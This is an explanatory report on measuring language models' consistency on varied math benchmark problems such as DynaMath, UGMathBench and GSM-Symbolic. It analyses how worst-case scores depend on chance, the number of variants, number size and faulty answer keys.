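Changing the prompt can move average and worst-case accuracy in opposite directions. When the team added three worked examples, GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.9%, but its worst-case accuracy fell from 34.7% to 32.3%. The team's prompt to discourage memorised answers raised both scores, to 65.6% on average and 36.1% in the worst case, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

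Results also varied between topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.0% on algebra and solved all ten variants of 32 of the 51 questions. In analytic geometry, which includes many questions about graphs of functions, it averaged 55.3% but solved all ten variants of only 18 of the 97 questions.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formulas to ten variants of its own maths questions with figures, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% on average and 72.4% in the worst case.

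### UGMathBench, January 2025

Xu and colleagues tested 23 models on three versions of each of their 5,062 homework problems. They too set the temperature to zero and gave no worked examples. Many of the problems ask for several answers, 2.77 on average, and the model has to get all of them right. The team limited responses to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which might have cut off long solutions before they reached an answer.

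| Model | Average accuracy | Effective accuracy | Reasoning gap in points | Robustness efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 68.0% | 56.3% | 11.7 | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.4% | 49.9% | 10.4 | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct (2024) | 57.0% | 45.9% | 11.2 | 24.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 49.5% | 37.0% | 12.5 | 33.7% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct (2024) | 36.4% | 25.2% | 11.2 | 44.7% |

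The best model, o1-mini, scored 68.02%, 67.95% and 68.04% on three versions of the test with different numbers, but it solved all three versions of only 56.3% of the problems. It must therefore have solved partly different problems each time, which the totals alone don't show. Model Q has the same pattern, with equal column totals but mistakes in different rows.

The team's error analysis gives a rough idea of how common such mixed results were. In a random sample of 100 problems that o1-mini had failed in at least one version, it had failed 56 in all three. If the sample is representative, o1-mini solved about 56% of the whole benchmark every time, failed about 24% every time and got mixed results on the remaining 19% or so. Most of the problems missing from its effective accuracy were therefore ones it failed in every version tested.

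Across the models in the table, the gap stays between 10 and 13 points while average accuracy nearly doubles, so the stronger models lose a smaller share of their successes, as the robustness efficiency column shows. Averaged over all the models, effective accuracy ranged from 62.8% in arithmetic to less than 10% in abstract algebra, differential equations and financial mathematics.

GPT-4o scored 49.9% in this table and 34.7% in DynaMath's. Figures in the questions may well make it less consistent, but these scores don't establish that, because it also has ten chances to make a mistake on each seed question in DynaMath, compared with three here.

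### No human worst-case score

Zou and colleagues give an average human score of 77.3% for DynaMath. This should be compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of 64.8%, which is 12.5 points lower, rather than with the best model's worst-case score of 35.3%. In algebra and statistics, Claude's average was slightly higher than the human one.

The human test could not have produced a ten-variant worst-case score. The team generated two new variants of each seed question, 1,002 in all, divided them into 20 questionnaires of 50 or 51 questions, and recruited 20 science and engineering students to answer them. Each student answered too few questions to have tried ten variants of most seed questions, let alone all of them.

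UGMathBench has no human worst-case score either, because the students' homework results are also averages. The last-attempt average includes students who tried again after a wrong answer, which the models could not do in the main test.

It is hard to judge how bad the models' scores are without a human worst-case score. The students got more than a fifth of the variants wrong, although Zou and colleagues describe DynaMath's variations as no challenge to humans. The students' worst-case accuracy over ten variants would be close to 77% if they didn't know how to solve certain questions, as with Model P, but could be lower than Claude's if they made careless mistakes across many questions, as with Model Q. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people all ten variants of the same questions, and even then they might improve with practice from one variant to the next.

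## How much of the gap is chance

One DynaMath question gives the values of a cubic function at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 3, 19, 63 and 159, and asks for the value at x = 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set up the right equations for the coefficients of ax³ + bx² + cx + d. It found a and d correctly but made a mistake solving for b and c, and answered 391 instead of 331. Calculation errors like this made up 18.9% of the Claude failures that Zou and colleagues classified, and were the largest group of errors that Xu and colleagues found for o1-mini.

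Claude's method was sound here, but worst-case scoring gives it no credit for the whole seed question. Slips like this create a gap between average and worst-case accuracy even if the model knows how to solve every problem it gets right on average.

### Small slips, many chances

Suppose a model answers each variant correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all M variants right is then p^M.

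| Right on each variant | All of 3 variants | All of 10 variants | All of 100 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | almost 0% |

A model with an independent 10% chance of getting each variant wrong has a worst-case accuracy of 35% over ten variants, about the same as the best model on DynaMath. With 100 variants, even a model with a 1% chance of error on each fails most seed questions.

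Random slips can explain a large average-to-worst gap, but they don't have the same effect on the original-to-variant drop. That drop is a difference between two averages, and a model that slips equally often on both kinds of question loses the same amount from each. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports three separate runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same 87 advanced problems and rewritten versions of them. Individual answers changed between runs, but accuracy on the rewritten versions was 20 to 26 points lower every time, which chance can't easily explain.

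### When some seed questions are harder than others

GPT-4o averaged 63.7% on DynaMath. If it had a 63.7% chance of answering each variant correctly, it would get all ten variants of a seed question right only 1% of the time. Its worst-case accuracy was 34.7%, so its chance of success must differ greatly between seed questions.

Differences in a model's chance of success between seed questions always raise its worst-case score for a given average. A model with an 80% chance on every seed question gets all ten variants of a question right 11% of the time. If it is always right on half of the seed questions and right 60% of the time on the other half, its average is still 80%, but its worst-case accuracy is 50%. In general, worst-case accuracy is the mean of p^M over the seed questions, where p is the model's chance on a randomly drawn variant of a seed question and M is the number of variants.

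Nobody outside the DynaMath team can read these chances off the two published scores, but a standard curve can stand in for them. The beta distribution describes how a quantity between 0 and 1 is spread out, and two numbers, α and β, set its shape. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) uses it to model the chance of a correct response when a model answers simple problems many times. Under this distribution the two scores are

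average accuracy = α ÷ (α + β)

worst-case accuracy = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + M − 1)/(α + β + M − 1).

For GPT-4o, the values that match both scores are about α = 0.49 and β = 0.28. Zou and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated here from their published scores. They give an average of 0.49 ÷ 0.77, or 63.6%. The ten factors of the product run 0.636, 0.842, 0.899 and so on up to 0.971, and multiply to 34.7%.

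Because α and β are both below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most seed questions near one end or the other. On this fit, GPT-4o has a more than 90% chance of answering correctly on 39% of the seed questions and a less than 10% chance on 14%. The other 47% lie in between and cause most of the gap.

The same curve gives the score that GPT-4o would get with a different number of variants:

| Variants per seed question | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
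| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected worst-case accuracy | 64% | 48% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 18% |

The model is the same in every column, yet a tester could report a score of 48% or 18%. The score keeps falling toward zero as the number of variants, M, grows. For large M it is close to 0.66 × M^−0.28, so each doubling of M reduces the score by about 18% of its previous value. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the corresponding rule for failures, which gives the share of problems that a model fails in all k attempts.

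The 48% is fairly certain, since the two published scores alone limit the three-variant figure to between about 38% and 57%. The 18% is much less certain. If GPT-4o always solves 34.7% of the seed questions and is mediocre on the rest, its score would stay near 35% with 100 variants. If it instead has about a 93% chance of solving any variant of two thirds of the questions and no chance on the others, its score would fall almost to zero. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that one method of fitting a beta curve gave a visibly skewed result when the true success rates were spread evenly, which is another risk of extrapolating from such fits. Some DynaMath seed questions also have so few variants that 100 draws would mostly be repeats.

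The curve also can't show why GPT-4o gets some variants wrong. If a seed question has p = 0.7, the model might have a 30% chance of failing any given variant, or it might always solve 70% of the variants and always fail the rest. The expected worst-case score is the same in both cases when the variants are freshly drawn.

### Does the gap settle after three variants?

Because MATH()'s gap was almost stable at three sets of variants, Srivastava and colleagues conclude that more sets would make no material difference. The curve for GPT-4o suggests why a gap might look stable when it isn't. GPT-4o loses about 5 points going from two variants to three, and only 1 going from nine to ten. The drops shrink quickly, but between three variants and ten they still add up to another 13 points.

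GPT-4's score on MATH() may well have levelled off sooner. Many of the problems it solved in all four forms never changed, which helps keep the score from falling. Requiring a correct answer to the original question also removes many unreliable successes before the first variant. But three sets of variants are too few to show whether the score has stopped falling or is still falling slowly.

Srivastava and colleagues also argue that a model is extremely unlikely to solve the original and three variants by accident. This is true of a model that guesses, but one with an unreliable method that has a 70% chance of solving each problem gets all four right 24% of the time. A model with a 90% chance gets all four right 66% of the time, and MATH()'s formula gives it a reasoning gap of 27%, although it does equally well on originals and variants and has memorised nothing.

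The number of variants also explains much of the difference between GPT-4o's scores on DynaMath and UGMathBench. With three variants instead of ten, its DynaMath score would be around 48%, close to the 49.9% it got on UGMathBench. That would still be about 15 points below its average on DynaMath, compared with 10 points on UGMathBench, so questions with figures may make GPT-4o somewhat less consistent, but by far less than the published scores suggest.

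### DynaMath's reply

Zou and colleagues tested whether random errors cause the gap by having four models answer one variant of each seed question five times and measuring how often the answers matched the first one. This repetition consistency was between 92.5% and 99.0%. The ratio of worst-case to average accuracy is much lower, at 54% for GPT-4o, and the team concludes that the models are far less consistent across variants than across repeats.

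However, this compares a figure for one question with a figure for ten. If GPT-4o repeats any given answer 94.1% of the time, and changes are equally likely on every question, it repeats all ten answers for a seed question only 54% of the time (0.941¹⁰). Qwen2-VL-72B, with a consistency of 98.9%, would do so 90% of the time. The reply is therefore much weaker for GPT-4o than for Qwen.

These compounded figures count any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another, so they can't be converted directly into scores. The published data allow a firmer estimate, also calculated for this report, of what the models would score if they answered one variant of each seed question ten times.

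If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly on any one run, two runs will differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). For GPT-4o, this averages at most 5.9%, the rate at which its answers change between runs, because correctness can change only if the answer does. The effect on a ten-repeat score, the share of questions answered correctly all ten times, depends on which questions change. Occasional correct answers to questions that GPT-4o nearly always fails would hardly matter. The score is lowest if GPT-4o never solves about a third of the questions and gets each of the others wrong 4.6% of the time, which matches both its average accuracy and its repetition consistency. It would then answer 42% of the questions correctly all ten times, so 42% is a lower limit.

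| Model | Repetition consistency | Compounded over ten | Average accuracy | Ten repeats all right, at least | Ten variants all right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 54% | 63.7% | 42% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.5% | 46% | 60.5% | 34% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 98.9% | 90% | 55.1% | 50% | 28.3% |
| InternVL2-76B | 99.0% | 90% | 54.0% | 50% | 24.6% |

By this estimate, random changes between runs explain at most 5 of the 27 points in Qwen's gap. For GPT-4o, they could explain anywhere from 3 to 22 of the 29 points. Zou and colleagues are therefore right about Qwen and InternVL2, but their evidence leaves the question largely open for GPT-4o and Gemini.

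GPT-4o's lower limit of 42% may be slightly too high. The team measured consistency by comparing five responses with the first. If the first was one of the five, it always matched itself, which would have inflated the result. GPT-4o's real consistency would then be 92.6% and its lower limit 37%, barely above its actual worst-case score. Qwen's limit would fall only to 49%.

### Failures that repeat

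Zou and colleagues have better evidence than the overall consistency figures. They counted the seed questions that a model could solve in some variants but, in others, got wrong with the same answer on all five or ten repeats. There were about 109 of these for GPT-4o (21.8% of the 501 seed questions) and 150 for Qwen2-VL-72B (29.9%). The share was 18.4% for Gemini and 28.3% for InternVL2-76B. The |x − a| question is one of those counted for GPT-4o.

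Independent errors are very unlikely to explain these repeated failures. With independent errors, a model that solves a variant nine times out of ten would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing it five times in a row. GPT-4o failed at least one variant of 327 seed questions, and for a third of those it failed the same variant every time. For Qwen the share is about 42%. However, the team doesn't say whether the models also repeated their successes, and a single success on a yes-or-no question may be a lucky guess.

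Repeated runs at a temperature of zero are not independent tries, because the model picks the most likely next word at each step and so tends to write the same solution again. Take a model that at a normal temperature has a 55% chance of answering one variant correctly and a 45% chance on another. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would get the first right every time and the second wrong every time. Its results would look consistent, although its chance of success on both variants is close to 50%.

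Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a similar case, a true-or-false test where the model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0, and the variance triples to 1/4 because the randomness within each question has become a difference between questions. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

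The repeated failures show that GPT-4o's and Qwen's results at temperature zero depend on the variant, and a user who runs the models at that setting will see the same failures. But some of these failures may occur because two possible next tokens are almost equally likely and a small change in the question's numbers changes which one the model picks, rather than because the model's method breaks down for certain values.

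Repeating the same wrong answer is also weak evidence of a fixed misconception. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model's answers with and without a written chain of reasoning. With reasoning, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, and the model produced 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 instead of 522. A reasoning model can therefore look more consistent because its errors are more alike. Recording how often repeated attempts are correct is safer than recording how often they agree.

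### Repeats against variants

To test for chance directly, testers would ask M different variants of each seed question once each, and also ask one randomly chosen variant M times, with the same prompt and temperature. The repeat score is the share of seed questions for which all M repeats are correct, and it shows how far chance alone would lower the score. Average accuracy minus the repeat score is the part of the gap due to chance, and the repeat score minus worst-case accuracy is the part due to differences between variants.

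In a hypothetical test, two seed questions, X and Y, have ten variants each. The model has a 70% chance of solving each variant of X, but on Y it always solves the same seven variants and always fails the other three. If it answers each variant once, it will typically get about seven right on both questions, so nobody could tell them apart from those scores.

| Seed question | Average accuracy | Ten repeats of one variant, chance of all right | Ten different variants, chance of all right |
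| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 0% |

Asking the same variant repeatedly separates the part of the gap due to chance from the part due to differences between variants. Chance accounts for the whole gap on X and none of it on Y. Apart from sampling error, the score on repeats can't be lower than the worst-case score, because the variants a model is weak on lower the score on every set of different variants but only on some sets of repeats.

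For DynaMath, this test would take at most 5,010 more answers per model. It would be better to run it at the temperature people normally use for the model, since a temperature of zero would hide near-ties.

Most studies ask each variant only once, which is a good design for measuring an average. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tests programming agents on 20 versions of each task, and proves that for a fixed number of runs, one run per version gives the most precise estimate of the average drop. But this design can't show how much of the variation comes from the versions and how much from the agent. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the spelling, spacing and wording of benchmark questions, and found that such changes could account for up to half of the variance in a model's marks. Because they ran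 each version once, they treat their measure of this sensitivity as an upper limit that also includes random variation.

Two of the maths studies already have most of the data for the test. Yao and colleagues collected several responses to each VAR-MATH variant from their smaller models, at a temperature of 0.6. They compute the strict score by drawing one response per variant, but they could just as well draw five responses to a single variant, which would help to interpret their findings. On problems from one competition, Light-R1-7B-DS scored 78.6% on the originals, 75.8% on average over the variants and 54.9% on the strict score. Nearly all of the fall from 78.6% to 54.9% appears only when the model has to get up to five variants right at once. Yao and colleagues treat the fall as a sign that the model is tied to particular numbers, but a model that makes occasional mistakes would also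 lose points on the strict score.

Li and colleagues come even closer, with 48 responses to each of 100 original competition problems and 16 to each of three paraphrases and three renumbered versions, all at a temperature of 0.7. However, they count a version as solved if any of its 16 responses is right. A model with only a 20% chance per response would pass that test 97% of the time, so the test reduces the effect of bad luck but also hides unreliability. By this measure, the released Qwen3-4B solved at least one paraphrase for 89% of the problems and all three for 84%, so there were few problems it could solve in one wording but never in another. The same responses could show how often the model gets every version right with one try at each.

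### Measures built on repeats

Researchers who test AI agents already use the repeat score on its own. *τ-bench*, the customer-service test, calls it pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded at τ-bench's shop-assistant tasks 61% of the time on one attempt but only 25% on all of eight. This drop is as steep as GPT-4o's on DynaMath, even though the tasks stayed the same between attempts. The comparison is loose because each attempt is a whole conversation, which can go differently each time.

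Requiring success on every repeat of the same task lowers some models' scores more than others'. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 office tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3% of single attempts, but succeeded in all 20 only an estimated 11.8% of the time. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 58.3% and 46.9%. If a benchmark reported only average and worst-case accuracy, readers could mistake a difference like this for a difference in how well the models cope with new numbers.

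*Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) offers a less severe version, G-Pass@k, which is the chance that at least a chosen share of k attempts is right. At a share of 100%, this equals pass^k, and as the share approaches zero, a single success is enough. Testers could also apply it to variants. For example, requiring eight right out of ten would allow an occasional slip but still catch a model that fails half of the variants.

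The repetition figures for DynaMath's 2024 models may not carry over to newer ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 the same questions at least 30 times and measured how much of their error came from inconsistency. Inconsistency made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. Their tests covered science and general knowledge, not maths, and they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Still, a long solution has many steps where a model can slip, so the part of the gap due to chance needs measuring again for each new model.

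### Error bars

A benchmark's seed questions are a sample of those its builders might have chosen, so its scores are uncertain even if a model's answer to each question never changes. Miller recommends reporting this uncertainty as a standard error. For a score s based on n independent questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a range of about two standard errors either side of the score covers the true value in roughly 95% of such tests.

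Worst-case accuracy gives each seed question a single mark, so the sample size for DynaMath is 501. GPT-4o's 34.7% has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% range from about 31% to 39%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.6-point lead over GPT-4o is far too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen2-VL-72B's 1.4-point lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro is also too small to show which model is better in the worst case. Comparing those two models question by question would be more precise, as Miller points out, because many of the same questions are hard for both.

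GPT-4o's answers to the ten variants of a seed question are correlated. If it solves nine of them, it will probably solve the tenth, so the tenth answer adds little information. Setting n to 5,010, the number of variants, treats all the answers as independent, so the resulting standard error for GPT-4o's average accuracy, 0.7 points, is too small.

Miller's solution is to treat related questions as a cluster. One example, MGSM, has almost the same structure as DynaMath, with 250 maths problems each written in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent and 1.62 points when they were clustered. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error. When every cluster is the same size, testers can simply average the marks within each seed question and use those averages as their data.

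With the beta curve for GPT-4o, this gives a standard error of about 1.7 points for its average accuracy, two and a half times what it would be if the 5,010 variants were independent. The variants give about as much precision as 820 independent questions. The average-to-worst gap of 29 points has a standard error of around 1.5, so it is too large to be sampling error, whatever its cause. Dependence between variants also affects the significance tests that Długosz and colleagues applied to GSM-Symbolic.

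Adding variants barely reduces this uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers to a given question from the noise in the choice of questions. More answers reduce only the first. Even with unlimited variants of the same 501 seed questions, GPT-4o's average would have a standard error of 1.6 points. Halving it would take about 2,000 seed questions. UGMathBench has 5,062, so the standard error of GPT-4o's effective accuracy is 0.7 points. That figure applies only to the three-variant score. A tester who drew ten variants, or searched for ones that GPT-4o fails, would be measuring a different quantity.

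## When the variants are harder than the original, or wrong

A model can also lose marks because new numbers make a problem harder than the original, or because the generator produces a wrong answer key. A dispute about GSM-Symbolic, Apple's benchmark of varied GSM8K word problems, centres on the size of the numbers.

### What GSM-Symbolic measured

Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 GSM8K questions at random and sorted the 50 variants of each into 50 sets, with one variant of every question in each set. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges to test logic rather than arithmetic. To check the answer keys, they read ten variants of each question and later looked again at any variant that fewer than two models had solved.

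They tested 25 models. Four came from OpenAI, and the other 21 were open models with between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each model saw eight worked examples and a prompt to think step by step. These are some of the results:

| Model | 100 original questions | Average over 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 3.6 points |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 3.0 points |
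| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 2.0 points |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 1.6 points |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the scores on the 50 sets. Scores stayed close to the original ones when the team changed only names, such as those of people, foods and currencies. Changing the numbers lowered the scores and spread them out more, and changing both names and numbers had the largest effect.

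The team also made some problems harder on purpose. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version adds a third price after 25 minutes, and the longest also takes 25% off bills above $10. Across all the templates, Gemma2-9B-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% with one extra clause and 41.8% with two. GPT-4o's fell only from 94.9% to 93.9% with one and 88.0% with two.

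Another version adds an irrelevant detail. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions like this, GPT-4o scored 63.1% and Gemma2-9B-it 22.3%. The added clauses make different problems, so these serious failures don't show how consistently a model solves variants of one problem.

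Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as one possible reason that scores drop from the original questions to the variants. Their main hypothesis is that language models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

### Fifty scores from 100 questions

They base part of their argument on the spread between sets. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although every set requires the same reasoning.

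This spread is not worst-case accuracy, because it compares the totals of whole sets and ignores which questions a model got wrong in each. It is also no larger than chance would produce. If a model has a 79.1% chance on each of 100 questions, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.791 × 0.209 ÷ 100) = 0.041, or 4.1 points.

The observed standard deviation is 3.0 points. It is lower because seed questions differ in difficulty, and those that a model always solves or always fails add nothing to the spread. With 50 sets and this standard deviation, the best and worst scores are typically about 13 points apart.

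Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that any spread matters, because an ideal reasoner would have none. Gemma2-9B-it's spread of 3.0 points does imply that it gets one right and the other wrong about 18% of the time when given two random variants of the same seed question. But occasional slips would produce this inconsistency just as well as not knowing the method.

A re-test by Długosz and colleagues allows an estimate of worst-case accuracy on these questions. They found that on 56 of the 100 seed questions, Gemma2-27B-it answered the original and all 50 variants either all correctly or all incorrectly. Since it averaged 87.6% on the variants, it must have been always right on between 45 and 56 of the seed questions. Its worst-case accuracy was therefore more than 30 points below its average on the variants, though that average was only 2.4 points below its score on the originals.

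### How solid is the drop?

The scores on the original questions also have a margin of error. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original scores as exact and tested whether the scores on the 50 variant sets centred on them. Most of the drops were statistically significant under that test. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the original questions are a sample too, so the test should compare two uncertain scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't accept the assumptions behind this second test, but they concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions.

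The drop in 21 of 25 models' scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 25 models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than a typical variant, nearly every model would score lower on the variants.

To compare each original question with its own variants, Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a mixed-effects logistic regression. The regression gives each seed question its own baseline difficulty and estimates by what factor the odds of a right answer change when a variant replaces the original. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. To see how much the result depends on the choice of questions, the team redrew the 100 seed questions at random 2,000 times, each with all its variants, and refitted the regression each time.

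Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop over all 20 was 5.3 points. The drop was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for only eight models. Twenty such tests will produce one significant result on average even if the variants have no real effect on any model's score. After a standard correction for this, the Holm-Bonferroni method, only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% was still significant.

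A drop can be real even if it isn't statistically significant, because with only 100 seed questions the test can reliably detect only large drops. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop, for example, wasn't significant. Eight results were significant, well above the one expected by chance, although the tests aren't independent because every model answered the same questions. Many small models probably do somewhat worse on these variants, but the evidence for any single model except Phi-2 is weak.

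The re-test also casts doubt on two of the original results. Gemma-7B had the largest drop in the first study, from 50.0% to 25.6%, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama3-8B appeared to gain 13.6 points on the variants in the first study but lost 7.6 in the re-test. In the first study's results, each of these models has the same variant score and standard deviation as its instruction-tuned version, so somebody may have copied a row by mistake. Długosz and colleagues suggest that the models have changed since 2024, which may explain other mismatches between the studies.

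### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues then compared the whole numbers in the original questions with those in the variants and found that the variants' numbers tend to be larger. They measured the shift with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two collections in the share of numbers below any one cut-off. The statistic was 0.12, meaning that at the cut-off where the collections differ most, the share is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

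Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed more three-digit answers in the variants but thought them harmless. Gemma2-9B-it got 98.9% of the calculations in its written solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. This small difference adds up because a word problem takes several calculations. If a question needs four and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of an error rises from 4.3% to 6.6%. That would explain about 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

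To separate the effect of number size from everything else, Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in its text, so each extra digit adds about one to the score. The shrimp question, with the numbers 12, 45, 8 and 180, scores 5.9. They added this score to their statistical model and checked whether the drop remained for the eight models where it had been significant. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop, and a lower ratio means a larger drop.

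| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
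| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Larger numbers significantly reduced the odds of a right answer for four of the eight models. For Phi-2, each extra digit cut the odds by about 24%. After allowing for number size, the drop was no longer significant in half of the cases, but that doesn't mean number size explained the whole drop. Gemma-2B's odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was just enough to make the drop non-significant. Phi-3.5-mini is the clearest case of number size explaining some of the drop, and even there much of it remains.

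The team also asked the eight models to write a short Python function for each question, so that the computer did the arithmetic. In both formats they tried, number size no longer had a significant effect on any model. Phi-2, which had dropped 20 points without code, scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants in one format, and 66.0% and 63.8% in the other. Only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop, of 4.4 points, and only in one format.

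So arithmetic looks like the main problem for Phi-2. The cause is harder to identify for the other models, because merely rewording the worked examples in plain English also left six of the eight models without a significant drop. Changing the format can also lower scores on the original questions. With the reworded examples, Llama-3-8B's score on them fell from 55% to 21%, and the model often gave no answer.

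Długosz and colleagues tested no commercial models, no recent models and none with more than 30 billion parameters. Their measure of number size also ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of calculation a question needs. Their results therefore weaken a general claim about language models but don't show how larger ones behave. The first study is more informative about larger models, and there the scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini hardly dropped or even improved.

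### Is a wrong sum a failure of reasoning?

Długosz and colleagues think that arithmetic mistakes should not count as reasoning errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues seem to agree in principle, since they tried to keep arithmetic out of their test. In their reply to critics, they used variants with new names and the original numbers, so the arithmetic can't have become harder. Gemma2-9B still failed some of these after solving the original. That is good evidence of inconsistency, but it does little to explain the drop in scores, because scores with new names were close to the originals on average.

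Arithmetic and logic are also harder to separate than either side suggests. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) introduces GSM-Ranges, a tool that replaces the numbers in GSM8K questions at six levels, up to sizes far outside the usual range, and sorts models' errors into logical and arithmetic ones. Logical errors also became more frequent as the numbers moved away from the usual range, even though the steps needed were the same. Models also calculated less accurately inside a word problem than when given the calculation on its own. So even if larger numbers account for a drop in scores, some of the extra errors may be mistakes about what to calculate.

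One answer in the re-test contains both kinds of mistake. Valeria has 71 building blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 238 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. Mistral-7B-Instruct added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and answered that the question contained an error.

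Either mistake is a problem for anyone who relies on the model for the number of balls. We can infer little from the wrong sum about whether the model has a general method, but subtracting the total from one of its parts is a much better sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

### Wrong answer keys

Valeria's question was sound, but some variants do contain errors. In *RePro*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) checked three methods that use language models to produce new versions of benchmark problems. In one of them, VarBench, a model drafts the generators, and the answer keys were right for 95.1% of the GSM8K variants and 87.4% of the MATH variants. The other two methods, which reword problems, did worse, at 87% to 89% on GSM8K and 80% to 81% on MATH.

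Some faults are easy to catch, such as a program that crashes because it takes the square root of a negative number. Others are harder to catch because the program still runs and returns a number. For example, one variant says that a week has eight days and asks how many hours are in a week, which leaves it unclear whether a model should use eight days or the actual seven.

Wrong answer keys limit every model's score. A perfect solver would average 95.1% on the GSM8K variants, because it would disagree with the key on the rest. The limit on its worst-case accuracy depends on how the wrong keys are distributed. If they occur independently across variants, they compound as a model's own mistakes do, and with ten variants only 0.951¹⁰, or 61%, of the seed questions would have ten correct keys. If some templates always give a wrong key and the others never do, the limit stays at 95.1% however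 many variants a tester draws.

| Where the errors sit | Ceiling with 1 variant | With 3 | With 5 | With 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, separate variants | 95% | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| GSM8K, whole templates | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| MATH, separate variants | 87% | 67% | 51% | 26% |
| MATH, whole templates | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

If the errors affected each variant independently, a perfect solver would have an average-to-worst gap of 34 points on GSM8K and 61 on MATH. Both are larger than the 29 points that GPT-4o lost on DynaMath.

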